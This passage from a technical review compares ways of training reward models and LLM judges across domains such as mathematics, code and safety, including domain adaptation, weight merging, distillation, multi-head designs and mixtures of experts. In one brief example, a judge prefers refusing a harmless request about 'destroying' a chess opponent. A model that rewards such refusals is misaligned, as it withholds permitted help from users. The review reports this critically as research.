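A builder may have preferences for one domain and only unlabelled prompts and answers for another. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method for this case, called DIAL. It adds a second output, the critic, to an ordinary reward model. Each training step has three parts:

1. The critic learns to give different scores to examples from the labelled domain and the unlabelled one.
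2. The language model underneath adjusts its internal representations so that the critic can no longer separate them.
3. The reward output learns from the labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

If the representations of the two domains become indistinguishable, a reward that works on one should work on the other. Wu and Choudhury prove a bound to this effect:

error on the new domain ≤ error on the labelled domain + (L/2) × W

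W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, roughly the smallest average distance that the examples in one would have to move to match those in the other. L limits how steeply the reward can change between similar examples. The proof assumes that one true reward applies in both domains.

They tested DIAL on a 2-billion-parameter model in four settings. The last two columns give the results for models that did have labels for the new domain. The figures are accuracies, except for the essays, where they are rank correlations with human scores:

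| Transfer | Labelled domain only | DIAL | New domain's labels only | Labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| Clean text to noisy internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten safety examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% | – |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 | 0.857 |

In the language experiments, DIAL matched a specialist that had labels for the new language. The difference between the last two columns is the transfer as defined at the start, with equal data per domain. Transfer was +2.0 points across languages, less than one point for noisy posts and practically zero for essays. Joint training helped most where the domains were the same Reddit discussions in different languages, so the standard could hardly differ between them.

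The method was limited on essays, where its rank correlation was 0.556, far below the 0.855 reached with essay labels. A simpler baseline, which also trained the model to write the preferred answers, reached 0.562.

DIAL can also remove shortcuts. In a small synthetic task, the model had to find the odd one out among five foods, and all the labelled examples came from one category, such as four fruits and a vegetable. An ordinary reward model learned to pick whatever was not a fruit, and did no better than guessing on other categories. DIAL found the odd one out in those categories too, without labels for them. Wu and Choudhury note that DIAL could still fail if the model matched fruits in one domain to vegetables in the other.

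The same objective could make the reward model worse on value domains with opposing standards. The toy formula for helpfulness and harmlessness works only if the joint model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. DIAL trains the model to remove differences between domains, which could include the difference between harmful and harmless requests. DIAL's assumption of one true reward allows such a formula, but a reward that switches sign between similar-looking requests is very steep, which makes L large and the bound useless.

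### Judges that learned a single task

The first experiments on new tasks showed that narrowly trained judges do poorly on them. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four published judges, trained for particular kinds of judgement, on one another's test sets. JudgeLM, which compares two answers, agreed with the reference verdict on 82.4% of its own test, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. But when it graded single answers, its grades correlated with the reference grades at only about 0.40, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus, a judge trained for grading. Prometheus scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test, or 54.2% when the researchers let it grade each answer separately and compared the grades.

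The judges also seemed to ignore new instructions. Replacing the original prompt with one about factual accuracy or toxicity left most scores for two of the judges roughly unchanged. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, all four judges scored below 50%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training on a single task turns a judge into a task-specific classifier. To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first wrote its verdict as text, the second used the same language model but output only a class or grade, and the third was a classifier about 20 times smaller. On JudgeLM's test they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively, and their verdicts resembled one another's much more than GPT-4's. The ability to write text evidently added little on that test. Some of that resemblance is expected, because all three models learned from the same labels.

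The study has no judge trained on all four datasets, so it can't show that joint training would fix the problem. The closest is Auto-J, which was trained both to compare answers and to grade them, in many scenarios. It transferred best, with a correlation of about 0.61 on Prometheus's test, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test (72.2% against 69.0%). However, Auto-J is almost twice the size of PandaLM, and it did no better than the narrower judges on the adversarial pairs.

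### A hundred tasks in one judge

Vu, Krishna and colleagues at Google trained a 24-billion-parameter model, FLAMe, on 102 tasks built from 5.3 million human judgements in earlier research (*Foundational Autoraters*, 2024). The tasks covered subjects including general quality, factual accuracy, mathematics, code and safety. In more than half of the data, the model had to compare two answers or grade one. In the rest, it had to classify an answer or explain a verdict. The team wrote instructions for every task and put all the tasks in one text format.

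These are its scores on 11 benchmarks that were not among the training tasks, next to those of the same model before this training:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of summaries | 13.3 | 48.0 | +34.7 |
| Claims checked against a document | 54.8 | 81.1 | +26.3 |
| Continuations of a text (ContrSearch) | 46.0 | 69.9 | +23.9 |
| RewardBench | 62.9 | 86.0 | +23.1 |
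| AlpacaFarm | 52.3 | 58.2 | +5.9 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless answers | 85.5 | 91.4 | +5.9 |
| Literary translation | 62.5 | 67.2 | +4.7 |
| Continuations of a text (RankGen) | 58.2 | 62.1 | +3.9 |
| Long answers to questions | 70.3 | 74.2 | +3.9 |
| Paraphrases | 48.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Poems | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |

FLAMe and two variants beat GPT-4 and the other commercial judges of the time on 8 of 12 benchmarks, one of which tested a task from the training data. But the gains on new tasks vary widely, and most of the large ones are on tasks similar to those in the training data. For example, the model had trained on pairwise comparisons from the same dataset as the summary ratings, and many of its training tasks involved judging whether a source supports a claim. Within RewardBench, accuracy on mathematics and code rose from 45.2% to 94.7% after training on pairs of correct and incorrect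 solutions, while accuracy on trick questions rose only from 61.2% to 66.2%.

The ContrSearch gain has no such obvious explanation, but it was fragile. Another 50 training steps on other data cut the score from 69.9 to 57.5. Scores on the other seven benchmarks changed by between −0.6 and +5.9 points. The team used at most 256 examples per task, so each accuracy score has a standard error of about three points.

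### Choosing the mixture with tail patches

Vu and colleagues found that their general mixture was not optimal for reward modelling. When they trained the model for 50 more steps on an equal mix of four preference datasets it had already seen, its RewardBench accuracy rose from 86.0% to 87.8%. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points on the trick questions but fell by 2.5 points on ordinary chat and 0.9 points on reasoning.

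They then looked for better weights for all the tasks at once, using a method they call tail-patch training:

1. Take a model that is partway through training on the full mixture.
2. Train a copy of it on one task alone, for up to 3,000 steps.
3. Rate the task's effect on chat, trick questions, mathematics, code and safety, from +2 for a large, stable gain to −1 for a clear loss.
4. Repeat this for every task.
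5. Give a weight of 100,000 to tasks that help in general, 30,000 for each category in which a task is especially useful, and 3,000 to the rest. The two best tasks for each of three weak categories get 200,000 instead.

The search measures task affinity by how training on each task affects results on each kind of test. A model trained from the start on the new mixture reached 87.0% on RewardBench with about a twenty-fifth of the training examples. That reduction doesn't count the search itself, whose 102 runs of 3,000 steps add up to about ten times as many steps as FLAMe's original training. Vu and colleagues point out that a builder runs the search only once per application and could use a smaller model for it.

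They also chose the weights using RewardBench itself, because they had no separate data that predicted performance on it. Results on RewardBench correlated only weakly with results on their other benchmarks. The new mixture did better than FLAMe on some of those, such as summary ratings and RankGen, and worse on others, such as AlpacaFarm and ContrSearch. How well a mixture generalizes therefore depends on the benchmark.

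### An unseen format

A judge can also meet a familiar standard in an unfamiliar form. Wu and colleagues had trained their image judges to answer yes or no about one image. They then showed them two images and asked which matched a text better, or which was safer:

| Judge | Matching the text | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.41% | 73.07% |
| Joint, supervised fine-tuning | 55.82% | 49.40% |
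| Joint, reinforcement learning | 60.59% | 82.23% |

The supervised judge had learned six tasks but still did worse than the untrained model. On safety it fell by almost 24 points, although it had scored 89.5% on single images. Training on several value domains did not prevent this, because all the training questions had the same form.

The judge trained with reinforcement learning handled the new format and gained nine points on safety, but only about one on matching. Wu and colleagues believe that writing out its reasoning helped it learn the standard instead of the format. That is plausible, but they did not test the specialists trained with reinforcement learning in the same way. A safety specialist might have done just as well, in which case the gain did not come from joint training.

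### Other reasons why a judge might generalize

A judge trained on many tasks may do well on new ones for at least four reasons other than the variety of its training tasks.

A judge trained on many domains may score higher because it started from a better language model. When Wang, Zang and colleagues replaced the base model of UnifiedReward with a newer one of similar size, accuracy on image understanding rose from 66.1% to 77.7%. The results in *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) call for similar caution. Its judges learned from comparisons, critiques, knowledge questions and judgements of style, which raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model over four benchmarks from 57.3 to 72.1. But a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 70.9 without this training and only 73.3 with it. About two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark,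 JudgeBench, where it had started at 23.2. That score is so low that inconsistent or badly formatted verdicts may have been part of the problem.

The CompassJudger-2 paper includes ablations, in which the researchers removed or changed one ingredient at a time. Removing the judgements they had generated and checked against known answers clearly hurt performance. Removing general instruction data made little difference to judging, and changing the loss function added 2.2 points. The researchers did not vary the number of domains, so the ablations don't show what effect variety has.

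New tests may also be closer to the training data than they seem, as with FLAMe's summaries. This closeness can matter even within one subject. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker language models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. For Olympiad-style mathematics, every judge lost accuracy, and retraining on the newer answers helped. All the judges also did worse on questions they had not trained on than on new answers to familiar questions. An added dataset from any domain could therefore improve a judge simply because it contains more recent answers.

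Variety of format may also help. FLAMe's and Auto-J's tasks differed in the kind of verdict required as well as in the values being judged. The supervised image judge's failure suggests that format can matter more than the number of value domains.

Finally, many domains usually mean more data. The following table sets out which explanations each comparison excludes:

| Comparison | Better starting model | More data | Test close to training | Variety of format |
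|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zang and colleagues, joint model and specialists | Excluded | Excluded for image understanding only | Not relevant, as both trained on the domain | Partly excluded, as each specialist learned to rank and to score |
| Wu and colleagues, two-image test | Excluded | Not excluded | New format, familiar standards | Excluded |
| Vu and colleagues, new benchmarks | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
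| Wang, Lin and colleagues, starting from forum data | Excluded | Not excluded | Mostly excluded | Excluded |
| Zhang, Cao and colleagues, four benchmarks | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

Of these comparisons, only UnifiedReward against its specialists isolates the effect of joint training, and it tests the model on domains it was trained on. For new tasks, *Omni-Reward*'s results favour joint training, while Su and colleagues' result on general chat is slightly against it.

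Some reward models trained on a single domain also generalize, including one trained on StackExchange's mathematics board and *CodeScaler*'s, which was trained only on code. Training on good preferences from one domain can evidently give a model much of what it needs to judge answers in others. To measure what further domains add, researchers would have to keep the number of pairs, the formats and the age of the answers fixed, vary only the number of value domains, and test on a held-out domain. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

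## Ways to keep one model while separating the learning

A builder who finds negative transfer can use separate reward models, much as Meta kept two for Llama 2. Several methods instead train on each domain separately, either for part of the training or in part of the network, and most still produce one model. Their results also help diagnose the cause of negative transfer. Suppose a joint model scores five points below a model trained only on mathematics, but another training method produces a model of the same size that matches every single-domain model in its own domain. Then the network had enough capacity for all the domains, and one scoring rule could fit all their labels. The gap must have come from something in the joint training, such as the data mix, the loss weights or the optimizer.

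If the new method closes four points of the five-point gap, capacity and contradictory labels together can explain at most the remaining point. If it closes none, the builder learns little, because there may be a good joint solution that neither method finds. The first conclusion fails if the new model has extra parameters or input, because additional experts add capacity and a domain label in the prompt can make contradictory labels compatible.

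### Averaging the weights of two judges

The simplest of these methods is weight merging. A builder trains two copies of the same starting model on different data, then averages their parameters:

merged parameters = α × parameters of model 1 + (1 − α) × parameters of model 2

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, used merging to build generative judges. One specialist graded single answers from 1 to 5 and the other picked the better of two answers, so the experiment combines judging formats, not value domains. The final models used DARE-Linear, a variant that randomly discards part of what each specialist changed and scales up the rest before averaging. This table shows the average correlation with GPT-4's grades on three test sets, and the average agreement with people's choices on three others:

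| Training | Mistral-7B, grades | Mistral-7B, pairs | Mixtral-8x7B, grades | Mixtral-8x7B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format only | 0.539 | 72.61% | 0.625 | 75.36% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.06% | 0.595 | 75.29% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.50% | 0.670 | 79.15% |

Joint training made both models worse at grading and hardly changed their accuracy on pairs. Merging beat the specialists in both formats and at both sizes. (One of the three grading results behind Mistral's 0.624 is 0.659 in this comparison but 0.617 in the paper's main results. The lower figure would reduce the average to 0.610, which is still the highest.)

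Limited capacity cannot explain why joint training hurt grading, because the merged model is no larger than the joint one. Contradictory labels cannot explain it either, because Kim and colleagues made the preference pairs from the graded answers. Each instruction had five answers with different grades, and in every pair they marked the answer with the higher grade as preferred.

To test whether merging helps only because averaging cancels random training errors, Kim and colleagues merged two specialists trained in the same format with different random seeds. Merging two graders gave a correlation of 0.517, below the single grader's 0.539, and merging two pairwise judges gave 72.21%, below the single judge's 72.61%. The gain therefore came from combining the formats. Why merging did this better than joint training remains unexplained. Kim and colleagues' best guess is that the two formats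 are similar enough to merge without damage but different enough to interfere in joint training.

Value domains may be harder to merge. Only one test set, with 221 pairs, is organized by values such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The merged Mistral model scored 74.66% on it, compared with 78.73% for the pairwise specialist and 80.09% for the joint model, although the merged Mixtral model scored higher than both of its counterparts. With so few pairs, a four-point difference could be due to chance.

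There is also a theoretical reason to doubt merging. If two scalar reward models haven't moved far from their common starting point, their scores change roughly linearly with their parameters, so the merged model's score is close to a weighted average of the specialists' scores. In the toy formula for helpfulness and harmlessness, one specialist uses r = c and the other r = −c, so an equal average is zero for every answer. Zeng and colleagues found that averaging scores worked badly for harmlessness. A real merged network can depart from this approximation, but *Prometheus 2* didn't test specialists with opposing standards.

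### Distilling three specialists into one judge

Value domains are the subject of RM-OPD, the method that Su and colleagues introduced in October 2026. They trained generative judges on 74,086 preference pairs, with nearly equal numbers from mathematics, code and safety, and compared plain mixing with distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs or probabilities of a teacher. Their distillation has four steps:

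1. Train one teacher for each domain with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts.
2. Start a student from the original language model and have it write eight judgements of each pair.
3. Send each judgement to the teacher for that pair's domain, which returns the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
4. Make the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher rates as more probable than the student does, and less likely to write the others.

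The training signal for a token is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

kept between −10 and 10. If the teacher gives a token 60% and the student gives it 30%, the signal is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student 50%, the signal is −2.30. Plain mixing, in contrast, gives the whole judgement one reward, although a judgement can be thousands of tokens long. The student learns from the preference labels only indirectly, through its teachers. The finished judge doesn't need the domain label that selects the teacher.

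They also give each teacher written criteria for its domain, which the student never reads, and they reweight the domains. Equal numbers of pairs had not given the domains equal influence, because judgements of mathematics are much longer than the others. Mathematics supplied 63.28% of the tokens, code 21.96% and safety 14.76%. The method therefore multiplies each domain's signals by

weight = target share of tokens / actual share of tokens

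With a target of one third each, these shares give weights of about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. A safety token then counts more than four times as much as a mathematics token.

The following accuracies, in per cent, are for judges built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each is an average over four test sets:

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
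| Specialists, each on its own domain | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 | 79.11 |
| Plain mixing | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 | 76.22 |
| Distillation with reweighting | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 | 79.49 |
| Distillation without reweighting | 86.11 | 70.42 | 76.13 | 77.55 |

Plain mixing scored 5.15 points below the mathematics specialist. The distilled judge, which has the same size and receives the same prompts, scored only 0.89 points below that specialist, nearly matched the code specialist, and beat the safety specialist. Limited capacity and contradictory labels can therefore explain less than a fifth of the loss in mathematics, unless chance distorted the results. That seems unlikely, because the distilled judge beat plain mixing on all four mathematics sets, by 3.1 to 5.6 points.

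In the same comparison, safety was the domain that caused trouble. When Su and colleagues added code to mathematics, plain mixing did not lower the mathematics score. When they then added safety, the score fell by 2.96 points with plain mixing and by 0.97 with the distilled judge.

The diagnosis is less clear when the starting model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Over 16 test sets, the specialists averaged 77.41%, plain mixing 71.45% and distillation 75.41%, so distillation closed about two thirds of the gap. The cause of the remaining two-point gap is unknown. On safety pairs from the RMB benchmark, plain mixing scored 72.18% and distillation 73.85%, both below the untrained model's 78.38%.

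### How much damage imbalance did

Removing the reweighting lowered the distilled judge's accuracy by 3.43 points in code and 2.48 in safety, and left mathematics almost unchanged. The teachers and the student's size stayed the same, so the unequal token shares probably caused these losses. The size of the losses is uncertain, because seven of the 73 questions in one code test account for 2.4 of the 3.43 points, and accuracy on the largest code test, with 8,866 samples, was 0.15 points higher without reweighting.

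Token shares don't explain the losses from plain mixing. Mathematics supplied the most tokens and lost the most accuracy, while safety supplied the fewest and lost the least. If token shares had determined the losses, we would expect the reverse order. Reweighting the domains in plain mixing would test this directly and requires no teachers, but Su and colleagues report no such run. Until someone tries it, builders can't know how much of the benefit they could get without distillation.

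### Separate teachers or denser feedback

Su and colleagues attribute the losses from plain mixing to gradient conflict and to the sparse reward. They infer the conflict from the falling accuracies and report no gradient inner products or cosines, so their results don't show whether a method such as PCGrad would have helped.

Feedback on every token might improve any judge, even one trained on a single domain. To separate this effect from the benefit of keeping the domains apart, one can compare the two methods as the number of domains grows. These are the accuracies in mathematics:

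| Training domains | Plain reinforcement learning | Distillation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.87 | 84.10 | +0.23 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.71 | 86.99 | +2.28 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 81.76 | 86.02 | +4.26 |

Denser feedback hardly helped when training covered one domain, but its advantage grew with each domain added. This is the best evidence that distillation reduces interference. However, the student trained on mathematics alone scored 2.8 points below its teacher, then did better than the teacher once code was added. The student's poor result on a single domain may have hidden a general benefit of denser feedback. There are also no matching runs for code alone or safety alone.

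The written criteria further complicate the comparison because plain mixing did not have them. They raised the distilled judge's average accuracy by 1.70 points, with the largest gain in safety. In one published example, a user asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent in chess. The distilled judge prefers the response with chess advice, while the judge from plain mixing prefers a refusal. Under the safety teacher's criteria, harmless requests that only sound alarming, including idioms and games, should get a real answer. That instruction, rather than separate training, may explain the distilled judge's better verdict.

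Distilling a single teacher trained on mixed data would show what dense feedback achieves without specialists. Adding the criteria to plain mixed-data training would show how much they contribute. *RM-OPD* includes neither run, so its experiments don't rule out denser feedback alone as the explanation for the gain, though it probably isn't.

Results outside the three training domains are mixed. On general chat, the distilled judge scored 60.98%, 1.55 points above the untrained model, while plain mixing scored slightly below the untrained model. On RMB tests where the judge must prefer the best answer to every rival, the distilled judge beat plain mixing by 5.30 points in creative writing and 6.75 in professional content. But on RMB's ordinary creative-writing pairs, plain mixing scored higher, 67.72% to 64.96%, so neither method clearly generalizes better to creative writing.

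### Separate scores on a shared network

An approach that uses fewer resources is to share most of the network and give each value its own head, a small final layer that turns the network's internal representation into a score. The heads can then use the same features in different ways.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three designs for judging answers to questions about images. GPT-4o gave each answer a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from −2 to 2, and two weights that say how much each value matters for that request. All three designs use the same 7-billion-parameter network:

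- The single design has one head, which learns the weighted score directly.
- The sequential design first trains separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, then freezes them and trains a small network to combine their scores.
- The parallel design trains heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score together.

On pairs whose labels differ by at least two points, the designs ordered the answers correctly this often:

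| Design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | – | – | 79.1% |
| Sequential | 92.6% | 87.9% | 85.5% |
| Parallel | 94.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential design's lower accuracy to errors that pass from the first heads to the combining network. The design also suggests a second explanation, which is that the combining network receives the value scores but not the request. An answer with a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −2 has a weighted score of 2 if only helpfulness matters for the request, and 0 if both values matter equally. The combining network receives the same two scores in both cases, so it cannot determine which weighted score is right. The request has become hidden context, which creates contradictory labels that the original data did not contain. In the parallel design, the weighted head receives the request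 through the shared representation.

The single head uses the same representation but scored 17 points below the parallel design. The two networks differ only in their small heads, so the single-head network had the capacity to learn the weighted score, and a rule existed that matched 96.3% of the labels. Training on the separate scores evidently helped the network find that rule. These accuracies measure agreement with GPT-4o, whose labels are probably more consistent than people's. The comparison also includes no helpfulness or harmlessness specialists, so it doesn't measure negative transfer between the two values.

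Detailed scores for every answer are expensive to collect, but a builder can combine a small set of them with ordinary preference pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two heads on one network. One learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other learns to predict scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and its loss is the squared error. The two datasets need not contain the same prompts. These are average accuracies on RewardBench for a model with 2 billion parameters:

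| Preference pairs | Preference head, alone | Preference head, joint | Attribute head, alone | Attribute head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.8% | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| 40,000 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |

Both heads gained from joint training. With 40,000 pairs, the preference head's accuracy on safety rose from 66.2% to 81.1%. In the version with fewer pairs, the attribute head of a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 66.0% to 79.9%. But each joint model learned from both datasets and each single-head model from only one, so more data could explain much of the gain. The attributes are also general qualities that people consider when they choose between answers, so conflict is less likely than it is between helpfulness and refusal.

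Both papers offer a proof that joint heads have smaller errors than separate training, but its assumptions exclude negative transfer. The argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. If two datasets carry information I₁ and I₂ about the same parameters, then with enough data the variance of the estimates is about

1/(I₁ + I₂) after joint training, compared with 1/I₁ after training on the first dataset alone

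with matrices in place of numbers when there are many parameters. More information can only reduce the variance. But this assumes that one setting of the shared parameters is right for both tasks and that training finds the best fit. Such a setting would not exist if the labels contradicted each other or the network were too small.

### Experts and routers

A mixture of experts contains several scoring networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one counts for a given input. It can therefore treat prompts differently, whereas heads use the same features for every prompt.

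Quan's DMoERM, the system behind the three-domain experiment on task affinity, uses experts at two levels. A router trained on category labels sends each prompt to one of five task models, for tasks such as roleplay or text creation. Each task model contains five or six smaller experts for particular capabilities, such as empathy and conversational sense in roleplay. A small network combines these experts' internal outputs into one score. Quan had a commercial chatbot compare answers on each capability twice, with the order swapped, and kept only the consistent verdicts.

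The full system agreed with human preferences 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the other methods Quan tested. In roleplay, ordinary training on the task reached about 56%, and the capability experts raised this to 68%. Most of the gain probably comes from these experts rather than from separating the tasks. A version with the experts but no division into tasks came second, well ahead of the other methods, while dividing the tasks without the experts barely changed average accuracy. The experts add new labels as well as new parameters, so their success is weak evidence about why an ordinary joint model falls short.

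Labels for tasks or capabilities are not essential, because a router can learn its own division. PrefMoE, which Yuan and colleagues built to judge robot movements, combines the scores of four experts:

score = Σ g_k × (score from expert k)

The router computes weights g_k that add up to 1 from the movement itself. A penalty keeps the average use of the experts equal. Without it, the router sent everything to a single expert within 1,000 passes over the data.

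Yuan and colleagues used the rewards to train simulated robots to walk, run and hop. The average performance score rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. The advantage depended on how varied the annotators were. With labels from ten people, four experts did about as well as one, but their advantage grew as the number of people increased to 100. On a door-opening task where annotators seemed to share one criterion, one expert succeeded more often than four (80.8% against 74.7%).

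This design still can't satisfy everyone when people choose differently between the same two movements. The router gets no information about who supplied a label, so each movement gets one score, however many experts there are. The experts can apply different criteria to different kinds of movement, but this helps only if people's criteria vary in that way. Each expert also adds parameters, so some of the gain may come from having a larger network. PrefMoE's results come from robot movements, which are very different from mathematics and safety, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

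### What experts specialize in

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Routing Weights* that routing shows which prompts an expert receives, not how it scores the answers. An expert that receives all the mathematics prompts is therefore not necessarily a mathematics specialist. The reward models they studied had 20 experts, each a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters.

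One study tested an existing design that encourages the router to divide up the prompts, measuring each expert's accuracy on the prompts where it had the most weight. On a general dataset of 700,000 pairs, the experts averaged 78.28%, almost 18 points better than the other experts on the same prompts. On preferences from Reddit, they averaged 52.21%, only 0.07 points better than the others. The whole model was right on 70.40% of the Reddit pairs, so it worked reasonably well even though its experts had not specialized.

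Wang and colleagues propose to look instead at how much an expert affects a decision:

contribution = router's weight × |expert's score for the preferred answer − its score for the rejected one|

They then trained a model whose experts differ in their contributions instead of their routing weights. On the Reddit pairs where an expert contributed most, its accuracy was 85.09%. This is partly due to how the pairs were selected, since a large contribution requires a large score gap, and models tend to be right more often when the gap is large. The other experts were only 3.24 points less accurate on the same pairs, and removing the expert changed the verdict on 7.23% of them. On the general dataset, its advantage over the others was 1.68 points, and removing it changed 1.29% of verdicts.

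The experts in this model are therefore largely interchangeable. Because they all receive the same frozen representation, they can weight its features differently but cannot learn new ones. Experts with several layers of their own, like Quan's and PrefMoE's, might differ more. To show that experts reduce interference, researchers should remove each one and check whether accuracy falls mainly in its supposed domain.

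### Labels and costs

The methods differ in what they require from the data and in how much work they add:

| Method | Labels, beyond ordinary preferences | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight merging, Kim and colleagues | Domain labels (here, formats) to divide the training data | A training run for each specialist and a search for good merging weights |
| Distillation, Su and colleagues | Domain labels during training | A reinforcement-learning run for each teacher, then one for the student, with teachers scoring every token |
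| Parallel heads, Wen and colleagues | No domain labels, but two scores and a pair of weights for every answer | Five GPT-4o annotations per answer |
| Joint heads, Zhang and colleagues | No domain labels, but a separate set of answers with attribute scores | Collecting those scores, with little extra computation |
| Task and capability experts, Quan | Task labels to train the router, and a preference for each capability | About eight times the usual training time for each task model, about $3,000 for labels, and memory for five task models |
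| Learned experts, Yuan and colleagues | None | Extra parameters for each expert, and a penalty to keep all of them in use |

Merging and distillation produce a model that needs no more storage than a plain joint one, although a distilled judge may write longer critiques. The written criteria made Su and colleagues' judgements about a quarter longer. Distillation requires access to the teachers' token probabilities, which rules out commercial judges that return only text. In its present form, it also requires the teachers and student to divide text into the same tokens. If a teacher is confidently wrong, the student learns its mistakes.

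Domain labels are easy to supply during training, when each dataset usually covers one domain, but harder to supply once people start using the model. Quan's system has to classify every new prompt, and a mistake sends the prompt to a judge trained for another task. The merged and distilled judges avoid this step, but they must infer from the prompt which standard applies.
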